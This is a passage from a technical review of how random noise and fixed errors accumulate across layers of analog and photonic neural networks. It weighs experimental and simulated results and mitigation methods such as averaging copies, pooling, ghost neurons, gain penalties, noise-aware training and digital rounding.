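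Conversion lets a computer rescale the signal and average several readings before passing the result on. Meyer and colleagues found that averaging four readings instead of using one reduced the error of a matrix product from 19.4% to 10.9% of the size of the correct result, and raised the digit network's classification accuracy from 91% to 98.1%. They had trained the network with simulated noise of similar size, so a network trained without noise might do worse.

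If each of the five layers of the CIFAR-10 network passed on the relative error it received and added an independent 10.9%, such errors would add up to 10.9% × √5 = 24% at the output. If the errors all pointed in the same direction, the total would be 55%. We can't tell from the published accuracies which estimate is closer, and computing the exponential bound would also require the norms of the trained weights.

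In the experiment of Ma and colleagues, a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, and the average over the hidden neurons is 0.52. The standard deviation of a single reading is therefore up to 0.5, fifty times the noise in the worked example. At that level, the noise vector of the 400 hidden neurons is about 10 long, while two vectors of 400 values between 0 and 1 are at most 20 apart. An error bound for this network would therefore be almost uninformative.

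The network still works because its output layer combines many neurons and because Ma and colleagues trained it with a model of the random clicks. They averaged five readings, which lowers the standard deviation per neuron to 0.22. The sum over all 400 neurons is then about 209 with a standard deviation of 4.5, or 2%. Differences between digits are smaller than this sum, so the relative noise in the useful signal is above 2%, but averaging reduces it in the same way.

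Noise in the output layer matters because no later layer averages it out. Ma and colleagues tested its effect by keeping the light in the hidden layer constant at about 1,040 detected photons per image and varying only the light in the output layer. Based on the energies they report, accuracy rose from 92.0% to 98.0% when the light in the output layer increased from about 3,100 to about 11,000 photons.

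Their deeper networks were tested only in simulation. A six-layer network for CIFAR-10, with one reading per neuron in the noisy layers, came close to the accuracy of conventional networks of comparable size. Training with the right noise model can therefore make a network with several consecutive, very noisy layers usable, at least if the real detectors behave like the model.

### Random noise or fixed error

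Averaging repeated readings can separate random error from fixed error, because it reduces only the random part. In Meyer and colleagues' processor, the error at first falls as the inverse square root of the number of readings, then levels off near 3%. They attribute most of this remaining error to imperfectly programmed weights. The fixed part therefore accounts for only about 2% of the squared error in a single reading. Averaging about 40 readings would reduce the random part to the size of the fixed part.

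Fixed error can still dominate in a wide layer. The processor handles only nine inputs at a time, so for a layer with more inputs, the computer adds up K partial products. If the partial products are independent, their sum and the random error both grow in proportion to √K, so the relative random error stays the same. An error that is identical in every partial product grows in proportion to K, so its size relative to the sum grows in proportion to √K.

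The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 8,192 inputs and needs 911 partial products. If the whole 3% added up in this way, the layer's relative error would be about 90%. The network's accuracy of 72% suggests that much of the fixed error varies between the partial products and partly cancels. Running this layer digitally raised the accuracy by 6 percentage points, so some of the loss comes from it.

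Fixed error was the larger problem on Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' chip. They programmed 500 random matrices and compared each result with its target using the fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average fidelity was 0.900 without corrections and 0.987 after they corrected for imperfect beam splitters, losses and heat spreading between components.

For matrices that preserve the length of a vector, the root-mean-square relative error of the output is √(2(1 − F)), so the corrections lowered the error from about 45% to 16%. Correcting for known device errors doesn't reduce random noise, so at least 87% of the original squared error was systematic.

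An error of 16% in every matrix would still be large, but the chip matched the digital network despite it. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained the network on the chip itself, so training could adapt the settings to the remaining fixed errors. Training can't adapt to random noise in the same way, because the noise changes with every run.

Both groups' devices also had to remain stable after calibration. Over two hours, the error of Meyer and colleagues' processor stayed within 1.1% of its average. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues held their chip's temperature to within 0.004 °C and used software to keep the incoming light constant during training.

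### Longer chains and loops

The interferometer meshes in the three-layer chip only redistribute light between the beams, so apart from losses they have a worst-case gain of 1 and cannot make a deviation grow exponentially. But each mesh loses about 1.3 decibels, which leaves 74% of the power. Ten meshes in a row would transmit about 5%, even without losses in the activation units. The noise of the final detectors would then be much larger relative to the signal. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues needed no amplifier for three layers, but a much deeper chip would probably need one, which would add noise.

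Chips made of indium phosphide can amplify light between layers. Shi, Calabretta and Stabile demonstrated a feed-forward network with an 8 × 8 chip of this kind in *Deep Neural Network Through an InP SOA-Based Photonic Integrated Cross-Connect* (2020). In a later all-optical design by Shi and colleagues, the activation transfers the sum of several input colours to a single output colour.

This transfer seems to limit the noise. *SOA-based All-optical Photonic Integrated Deep Neural Network with Stable Output Noise* (2022) reports a stable output error in an experiment that emulated how the signal-to-noise ratio evolves in such a neuron with seven input colours. The *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) warns that noise builds up along a chain of amplifiers, but says the noise compression in this type of neuron suggests that networks of any depth are possible.

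That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which emulated a neuron and did not run a deep network. We would expect a stable error if the neuron's response is flat enough to shrink incoming deviations. But a flat response also shrinks the differences between inputs, as in the simulated twelve-layer network of Semenova and colleagues. A convincing test would have to show that different inputs still produce distinguishable outputs at the last layer.

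A modulator suppresses noise only if the signal is strong enough to reach the curved part of its response. Ferreira de Lima and colleagues calculated that signals in highly connected networks on the silicon platforms of 2019 could not reach that part without more sensitive modulators, active electronic amplifiers or speeds below a gigahertz.

The loop of Kalinin and colleagues provides the best evidence that noise can stay limited over many analog passes. Each pass computes

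s_{t+1} = αs_t + βW tanh(s_t) + b + x,

where s_t is the signal after t passes, α and β are fixed positive gains, and x is the input after the digital first layer. The trained network has a fixed point, a signal that the loop reproduces exactly, and the loop pulls nearby signals towards it. Noise pushes the signal away on every pass, but the next passes shrink the deviation again.

By the triangle inequality, each pass multiplies a deviation by at most α + β‖W‖. If this value is below 1, the noise must level off. A fixed point can still attract nearby signals when the value is above 1, because the bound assumes the worst direction and the steepest part of tanh.

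Shrinking deviations usually shrinks the signal too, but the loop preserves the signal by adding the input again on every pass. In the earlier chain of ten neurons with gain 0.5, the signal almost vanished and the signal-to-noise ratio fell to 0.08. If every neuron in that chain also received the original input of 1, the signal would settle at 2, and with noise of 0.01 per layer the ratio would be about 173.

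One pass takes about 20 nanoseconds, so nine passes take about 180, but Kalinin and colleagues sample the signal for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise, long enough for about 320 passes. If the noise grew with the square root of the number of passes, it would be about 18 times as large after 320 passes as after one. The agreement on 99.8% of the labels makes such growth unlikely. It doesn't rule it out, because a label can stay the same while the scores change, and because the machine's readings cover many passes.

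Tasks with a continuous output are more sensitive. The loop reproduced a bell curve with a mean squared error of 0.004 and a sine curve with a mean squared error of 0.012. The largest visible misfit was near one minimum of the sine curve. Kalinin and colleagues suspect that their digital model of the machine, which they used for training, was not accurate enough there, which would make the misfit a fixed error rather than accumulated noise.

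### Simulations at several depths

Diffractive networks send light through a series of patterned masks. In *Restricted Modulation Freedom Enhances Noise Robustness in Coherent Diffractive Optical Networks*, Lim and Kim (2026) simulated such networks with 5 to 15 masks and added Gaussian noise to the input image. They compared masks that can set any brightness and phase with masks whose pixels are either open or closed.

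With seven masks and no noise, the flexible network classified 92.75% of the MNIST digits correctly and the simple one 90.92%. With noise, the flexible network's accuracy fell to 48.39% and the simple one's to 81.21%. The simple masks had this advantage under noise at every depth.

The masks never amplify light, and light keeps its total power as it travels through free space, so every layer has a worst-case gain of at most 1. The deviation of the light field therefore cannot grow with depth. Accuracy falls because the masks block signal as well as noise. The simple network lets through 3.2 times as much noise power as the flexible one but 8.6 times as much signal power, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 2.7 times as high.

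These results provide little evidence about the √L law, because the masks add no noise of their own and most of the noise was a constant offset. The noise had a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10, so the offset accounts for 95% of its energy. The simple masks were also more robust when the noise had a mean of zero.

The ratio of noise to signal power predicts the difference between the two designs well, but barely predicts which of 20 trained networks of the same design make more errors. The direction of the noise probably matters here, as it does in electronic networks. Physical diffractive networks also have fixed errors. Lim and Kim cite a chip on which fabrication and other experimental errors lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

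Calçado and colleagues simulated networks with noise inside the layers, using the data sheet of a commercial optical amplifier. The task was to predict the resistance of a yacht's hull from six measurements. They compared a one-layer network with a two-layer network whose second layer is a single module.

| Relative noise | Variance explained, one layer | Variance explained, two layers |
|---|---|---|
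| 0.1% | 92% | 99% |
| 25% | 86% | 82% |

The two-layer network performs better than the one-layer network when the noise is weak and worse when it is strong. Calçado and colleagues attribute this to the second layer amplifying noise from the first. Strong noise raises the unexplained variance by 6 percentage points with one layer and by 17 with two, nearly three times as much. If the second layer had gain 1 and added as much noise as the first, the noise variance would double if the noise in the two layers were independent and quadruple if it were fully aligned. Partly aligned noise could explain the result, but so could a second layer that slightly amplifies independent noise, and measurements at only two depths can't distinguish between them.

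## How can noise be kept from building up?

The error bound multiplies each layer's fresh noise r_k by the worst-case gains of all later layers and adds the results. A designer can therefore reduce the fresh noise, lower the gains or use fewer noisy layers. Averaging duplicated components reduces r_k but requires more hardware.

### Trees of copies

Averaging N copies of a signal, each with independent noise, divides the noise variance by N. Kosmella and colleagues propose two optical designs that average at every layer. Averaging only at the output would not remove the shift in the mean that nonlinear activations cause.

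The first design is a tree. The last layer receives signals from N copies of the layer before it, applies its weights to each signal, averages the N weighted sums and applies the activation to the average. Each of those N copies receives signals from its own N copies of the preceding layer, and so on back to the input. No two branches share a component, so their noise is independent. A network with L layers needs N^{L−1} copies of its first layer.

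Kosmella and colleagues prove that, for any feed-forward network with Lipschitz activations, this design can meet any permitted deviation and failure probability with a finite number of copies. The output then stays within the permitted deviation for all inputs at once, except with at most the permitted probability. In the proof, they give each layer a share of the permitted deviation and failure probability, then calculate how many copies make that layer's averaged noise small enough to stay within its share after amplification.

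The resulting number is enormous. In the worked example with gain 2 in every layer, suppose the permitted deviation is 1.0, or 0.1 per layer, and ignore the small safety margin for rare long noise vectors. Noise from layer 9 doubles on its way to the output, so 4 copies are necessary to halve it beforehand. Noise from layer 8 quadruples and needs 16 copies, and noise from layer 1 grows 512-fold and needs 4⁹ copies. In a tree these numbers multiply, which gives

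4^{1+2+⋯+9} = 4⁴⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷

copies of the first layer. The exponent is a sum over all layers, so it grows with the square of the depth. Kosmella and colleagues state the growth as K^{L(L+1)}L^L for some constant K. Their appendix has twice that exponent of K because it replaces every layer's exponent with the largest one.

They stress that this number is sufficient but may be far from necessary. The proof relies on the loose error bound, and it counts only one averaging step for each noise source, although the tree averages early noise again at every later junction. A linear network with Gaussian weights has a gain of about 2 per layer and a typical deviation of 0.32, so it would usually meet the limit of 1.0 without any copies.

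### The accordion-like design

The second design uses N copies of every layer, so the total number of copies grows only linearly with depth. The N copies of a weighted addition send their results into one combined beam. A splitter divides this beam into N equal parts, each carrying the average, and sends them to N activation units. Each unit feeds one copy of the next weighted addition.

Let y_ℓ be the averaged weighted sum of layer ℓ, which all N activation units receive. If combining and splitting add no noise, the next average is

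y_{ℓ+1} = W_{ℓ+1}(φ_ℓ(y_ℓ) + m̄_ℓ) + b_{ℓ+1} + n̄_{ℓ+1},

where m̄_ℓ and n̄_{ℓ+1} are averages of N independent noise vectors. This is the noisy-layer equation with 1/N of the noise variance. The accordion-like network therefore behaves exactly like the original network built from components with √N times less noise.

The design averages each noise source only once, just after it enters. From then on, every copy carries the same fluctuation, so averaging the copies again wouldn't reduce it.

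The 2023 preprint by Kosmella and colleagues gives a different covariance formula, which divides the inherited noise by N at every layer. Its derivation treats a layer's N inputs as independent, but the algorithm gives them a shared average. The formula fits the tree-like design, where the inputs are independent.

The difference is large in deep networks. In a chain of linear neurons with weight 1.2, each adding noise of variance σ², the variance after ten layers is 84.9σ². Two accordion-like copies halve it to 42.4σ². According to the preprint's formula, each layer would multiply the inherited variance by 0.72 instead of 1.44, so the variance would never exceed 3.6σ². Kosmella and colleagues conclude from the formula that enough copies keep the covariance of an arbitrarily deep linear network bounded. In the accordion-like design, no number of copies can bound a covariance that would otherwise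 grow without limit, because N copies divide the variance at every depth by N but leave its growth rate unchanged.

Kosmella and colleagues analyse the accordion-like design only for linear networks, but the design is equivalent to a network with less noise for any activation. The same derivation therefore guarantees, as the preprint does not, that N copies of each layer divide the error bound by √N. In the worked example, lowering the bound from 102 to 1.0 takes about 10,500 copies of each layer, which is impractical but far fewer than 10²⁷.

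In simulations of LeNet with noise levels estimated from optical hardware, 2 to 5 copies per layer gave good results. One extra copy per layer reduced the mean squared error by 59.1% in the tree-like design and by 51.5% in the accordion-like one. The second figure is close to the 50% reduction expected from halving the noise variance when the noise is small.

The tree needs many more layer copies for its small advantage. Kosmella and colleagues count seven layers in LeNet, so a tree with two copies per layer contains 127 layer copies, compared with 14 in the accordion-like design. With 18 copies per layer, or 126 in total, the accordion-like design should reduce the error by about 94%.

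### When copies are worth their cost

Duplicating an optical layer N times takes N times as much light. If thermal noise in the detectors dominates, sending all that light through a single layer would raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of N, while averaging N copies raises it only by √N. If shot noise dominates, both options raise it by √N. Copies are more useful than a single brighter layer when a component would saturate at higher power, or when its noise grows in proportion to the signal.

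Averaging copies reduces only the noise that is independent between them. If a shared laser causes a tenth of each copy's noise variance, averaging ten copies reduces the variance to 19% of its original value instead of 10%, and no number of copies reduces it below 10%. Averaging separate copies also reduces the effect of fabrication errors that differ between them, which repeated readings of one device cannot do.

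In the accordion-like design, layers can have different numbers of copies. If layer k would contribute a root-mean-square deviation of G_kr_k at the output with a single copy, and it has N_k copies, the total variance is the sum of (G_kr_k)²/N_k. For a fixed total number of copies, this sum is smallest when N_k is proportional to G_kr_k. In ten linear layers that each rotate the signal and double its length, about half of all copies should go to the first layer. This reduces the output variance by a factor of 3.3 compared with an equal allocation. If the layers only rotate the signal, an equal allocation is best.

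### Pooling

In *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks*, Semenova and Brunner (2022) duplicate neurons instead of whole layers. They replace each neuron with a pool of N neurons that receive the same input, and pass the pool's average output to the next layer. Pooling averages after the activation, so noise that enters before a nonlinear activation still shifts the mean. The accordion-like design averages that noise before the activation, so it also reduces the shift.

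Maksimov and colleagues write that pooling reduces the variance by the square of the pool size, and they cite Semenova and Brunner for this. But the formula of Semenova and Brunner gives a factor of N for independent noise. If each neuron has noise variance v, the variance of the average is

(v + v + ⋯ + v)/N² = Nv/N² = v/N.

A pool of three reduces the variance by a factor of three and the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.7. Semenova and Brunner confirmed in their trained network that pools of two and four raised the signal-to-noise ratio by factors of √2 and 2, respectively.

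Maksimov and colleagues tested pools of three neurons in networks with noise in only one hidden layer. Pooling helped in every layer, but less in the early ones. When the noise entered before the sigmoid, which already suppresses much of it, pooling restored almost the full accuracy. For noise added after the activation, they recommend pooling all later layers too, even if those layers add no noise. This should not help, because noise-free neurons with the same noisy input all give the same output, and averaging identical outputs changes nothing. A larger pool in the noisy layer would reduce the noise.

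### Subtracting shared noise

Pooling does not reduce noise that all neurons in a layer share. For additive shared noise, Semenova and Brunner add a "ghost neuron" to the layer. It receives no input, so its output consists only of noise, including the shared noise. The next layer subtracts this output, weighted to cancel the shared noise.

If a neuron's incoming weights add up to S, the shared noise reaches it multiplied by S. A ghost neuron with weight −S cancels this noise exactly, but adds its own independent noise, also multiplied by S. For example, 100 weights of 0.1 give S = 10. Shared noise with a standard deviation of 0.045 would contribute 0.45, while a ghost neuron whose independent noise has a standard deviation of 0.014 would cancel that and add 0.14. Pooling several ghost neurons reduces the added noise further.

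Semenova and Brunner tested both methods on a digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons and these two noise levels. Its accuracy was 97.54% without noise and 92.97% with it. Pools of four and a ghost neuron in the last layer raised the highest signal-to-noise ratio from 25 to 100, but the accuracy rose only to 93.1%, probably because shared noise in the last layer changes all ten scores equally, so removing it doesn't affect which score is highest. They then put ghost neurons in every layer and matched their weights to the sums of the other weights. The signal-to-noise ratio stayed in the same range, but the accuracy rose to 97.49%.

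### Lowering the gains

Small gains stop noise from growing, but they can also shrink the signal. CorrectNet, the method of Eldebiky and colleagues for chips with resistors as weights, lowers the gains during training by adding the penalty

β Σ_ℓ ‖W_ℓᵀW_ℓ − λ²I‖²

to the usual loss, where β sets its strength. The penalty is zero if every W_ℓ preserves angles and multiplies all lengths by λ. It therefore limits the operator norm and also makes the singular values more equal.

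Eldebiky and colleagues choose λ so that the worst-case gain stays at about 1 or below even with errors in the weights. In their main test, they multiply each weight by a random factor e^θ, where θ is normal with standard deviation 0.5, so most weights end up between 0.6 and 1.65 times their intended values. Their formula then gives λ = 0.34. If all 16 layers of the image classifier VGG16 reached this target, the weights alone would shrink a signal by a factor of about 30 million.

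Shrinking the signal matters less with weight errors than with additive noise. A weight error is proportional to the weight and to the signal, so scaling down a layer shrinks its signal and its error together. Additive noise stays the same size, so the same scaling would make the signal small compared with the noise. CorrectNet's results therefore don't show that such small gains would protect a network with additive noise.

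The penalty alone made the networks robust to errors in late layers, but not in early ones. Eldebiky and colleagues therefore added small digital layers that receive both the input and the output of an analog layer and correct its output. They froze the original weights and trained the correction layers with randomly drawn weight errors. The table shows average accuracies over 250 random draws.

| Network and task | Without errors | With errors | With CorrectNet | Extra weights |
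|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 100 image classes | 70.52% | 1.69% | 67.01% | 1.03% |
| VGG16, 10 image classes | 93.2% | 16.01% | 91.29% | 0.58% |
| LeNet-5, 10 image classes | 80.89% | 25.29% | 74.9% | 3.47% |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 98.79% | 84.58% | 97.47% | 5% |

For VGG16 with 100 classes, an automated search placed corrections after four of the first six layers. Correcting all six raised the accuracy only to 67.14% but needed four times as many extra weights.

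Orthogonal weights are a milder choice because they preserve the length of every signal, but each ReLU layer still removes about half of the signal's energy. Suppose the worked example starts with a signal of length 10. With orthogonal weights, the error bound is 1.0, but after ten ReLU layers the signal's length is only about 0.3 and the typical deviation is 0.14. If all weights are √2 times larger, the bound rises to 7.5 and the typical deviation to 0.32, but the signal's length stays at 10. The network with the larger bound therefore has a signal-to-noise ratio about 14 times as high.

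Low gains also restrict what a network can compute. Suppose a network has a total gain of at most 1 and assigns two inputs 0.5 apart to different classes. Their score vectors are then at most 0.5 apart, so at least one input has a gap of no more than about 0.35 between its top two scores. The language models of Newhouse and colleagues lost much of their accuracy under strict gain limits.

Rescaling a ReLU network's weights and biases can sometimes reduce the effect of noise without changing the function the network computes. If we multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the noiseless output stays the same. Noise added between the two layers then has a tenth of its former effect, as long as the larger signal stays within the hardware's range.

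Spreading a neuron's weights more evenly can also reduce noise. Semenova and Brunner compared two sets of 100 weights, each summing to about 1. The more even set multiplied the variance of independent noise by 0.14, and the less even set multiplied it by 3.4. As in the averaging network, even weights help only if all neurons share the useful signal.

### Training with noise

Instead of limiting the worst-case gains, a designer can train the network with the noise it will encounter. Suppose training minimises the squared distance between the output f and a target t. If noise changes the output by δ, the average loss is

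E‖f + δ − t‖² = ‖f − t‖² + E‖δ‖² + 2(f − t)·E[δ].

When the network fits its targets well, the last term is small, and training minimises the usual error plus the mean squared output deviation. For small noise, this deviation is approximately the first-order estimate σ²Σ‖J_ℓ‖_F², so training reduces the amplification of typical noise on real inputs. It doesn't penalise amplification for noise directions or inputs that don't occur in training.

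Networks can also reduce this penalty by making their signals larger, since additive noise has a fixed size. The simulated hardware therefore needs the same signal limits as the real hardware, or the trained network may rely on signals that the real hardware cannot produce.

Kolesnikov and Semenova trained digit classifiers with one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid neurons and different types of internal noise. Independent additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 clearly lowered accuracy during training. When they switched the noise off, accuracy came close to 90%, about the same as for a network trained without noise. With the noise on, the network trained with noise did better than one trained without it.

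Too much noise during training lowers accuracy even after the noise is reduced. With a noise standard deviation of 1.0, as large as the sigmoid's output range, the classifier reached only about 35% accuracy during training. Reducing the noise afterwards raised accuracy to about 60%, still far below the other networks.

Training with noise helped most against additive noise shared by the whole hidden layer. The networks kept almost the same accuracy even when this noise was stronger than during training. This is probably because they learned weights with the same sum for each output neuron, so shared noise raises or lowers all ten scores equally. Equal sums impose only 9 linear constraints on the 200 output weights, so they should reduce accuracy only slightly.

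Multiplicative shared noise did less damage to begin with, and training with it hardly helped. In this network, multiplying the outputs of all hidden neurons by the same positive factor doesn't change the order of the scores, so training has little to correct.

These classifiers have only one hidden layer, so they provide little evidence about how noise accumulates over depth. Kolesnikov and Semenova also tested recurrent networks of 1,000 tanh neurons that predict a chaotic time series and feed their own output back as the next input, so noise can build up over many steps. Independent additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.0014 was enough to destroy the prediction in networks trained without noise, but it took about 0.14 in networks trained with noise. Training with noise gave no such protection against shared additive noise, and it made predictions worse under shared multiplicative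 noise.

Other training methods target the deviation more directly. *Noise-resilient photonic analog neural networks* explores three in simulations of a ResNet classifier: adding Gaussian noise, stability training and knowledge distillation. Stability training penalises differences between the outputs for clean and disturbed versions of the same input. Knowledge distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, so a noisy network can learn from a noiseless one.

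All these methods can work less well if the designer misjudges the noise. In their 2025 paper on in situ fine-tuning, Kosmella, Stabile and Sanders present an algorithm that adjusts the trained parameters on the device without completely retraining the network, using gradients that account for the structure of the device's noise. In simulated five-layer networks for handwritten digits, it raised accuracy by up to 28% relative to the network with the misjudged noise. A relative gain of 28% would, for example, raise accuracy from 50% to 64%.

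### Restoring the signal digitally

An analog network can remove noise that enters after the activation by rounding its signals to fixed levels, as digital circuits do. Suppose the activations in the worked example can output only eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Before the next weighted sum, a circuit rounds each noisy signal to the nearest of these values. The result is wrong only if the noise exceeds half a step, or 7.1 standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in a trillion. The ten-layer network would therefore almost always produce exactly its noiseless output.

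The network loses precision because its signals are limited to three bits, or eight levels. With 16 levels, half a step would be only 3.3 standard deviations of the noise, so on average nearly one of the network's 1,000 signals would jump to a wrong level in each run.

Rounding doesn't remove noise from the weighted sum itself, because the noiseless sum can lie anywhere between two levels. If it lies close to a rounding threshold, a little noise can move the result by a whole step. For sums spread evenly between the thresholds, the mean squared error after rounding is about 0.8σΔ, where Δ is the step size. With σ = 0.01 and eight levels, this error is 0.0011, eleven times the original noise variance of 0.0001. A converter after an analog weighted sum therefore needs fine steps, which leave most of the noise in the signal.

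A layer computed entirely in digital electronics adds no noise, so its r_k is zero. The best layers to make digital are those that contribute most to the output error. If every layer has gain 2, making the first of ten layers digital halves the error bound. With gains below 1, the last layer usually contributes most. Meyer and colleagues improved accuracy by running their very wide last layer digitally.

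### Shallower circuits and networks

Noise and errors can also build up inside a single optical layer. A rectangular mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers needs 128 columns to perform every lossless transformation of 128 beams, and the light passes through every column. If each column loses 0.2 decibels, only about 0.3% of the light reaches the detectors.

A butterfly arrangement, which follows the steps of the fast Fourier transform, connects every input to every output in only seven columns. At the same loss per column, 72% of the light gets through. If each column adds an independent error of the same size, the total error is about a quarter as large. But the butterfly has 448 interferometers instead of 8,128, so it can perform only a small fraction of the possible transformations, and training has to find a good solution among those.

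Using fewer layers removes terms from the error bound. Going from ten layers to five lowers the mean-square bound from 0.32 to 0.22 at gain 1, and from 59 to 1.8 at gain 2. The shallower network may be less accurate without noise, so the best depth depends on the noise level, as it did in the yacht simulations of Calçado and colleagues.
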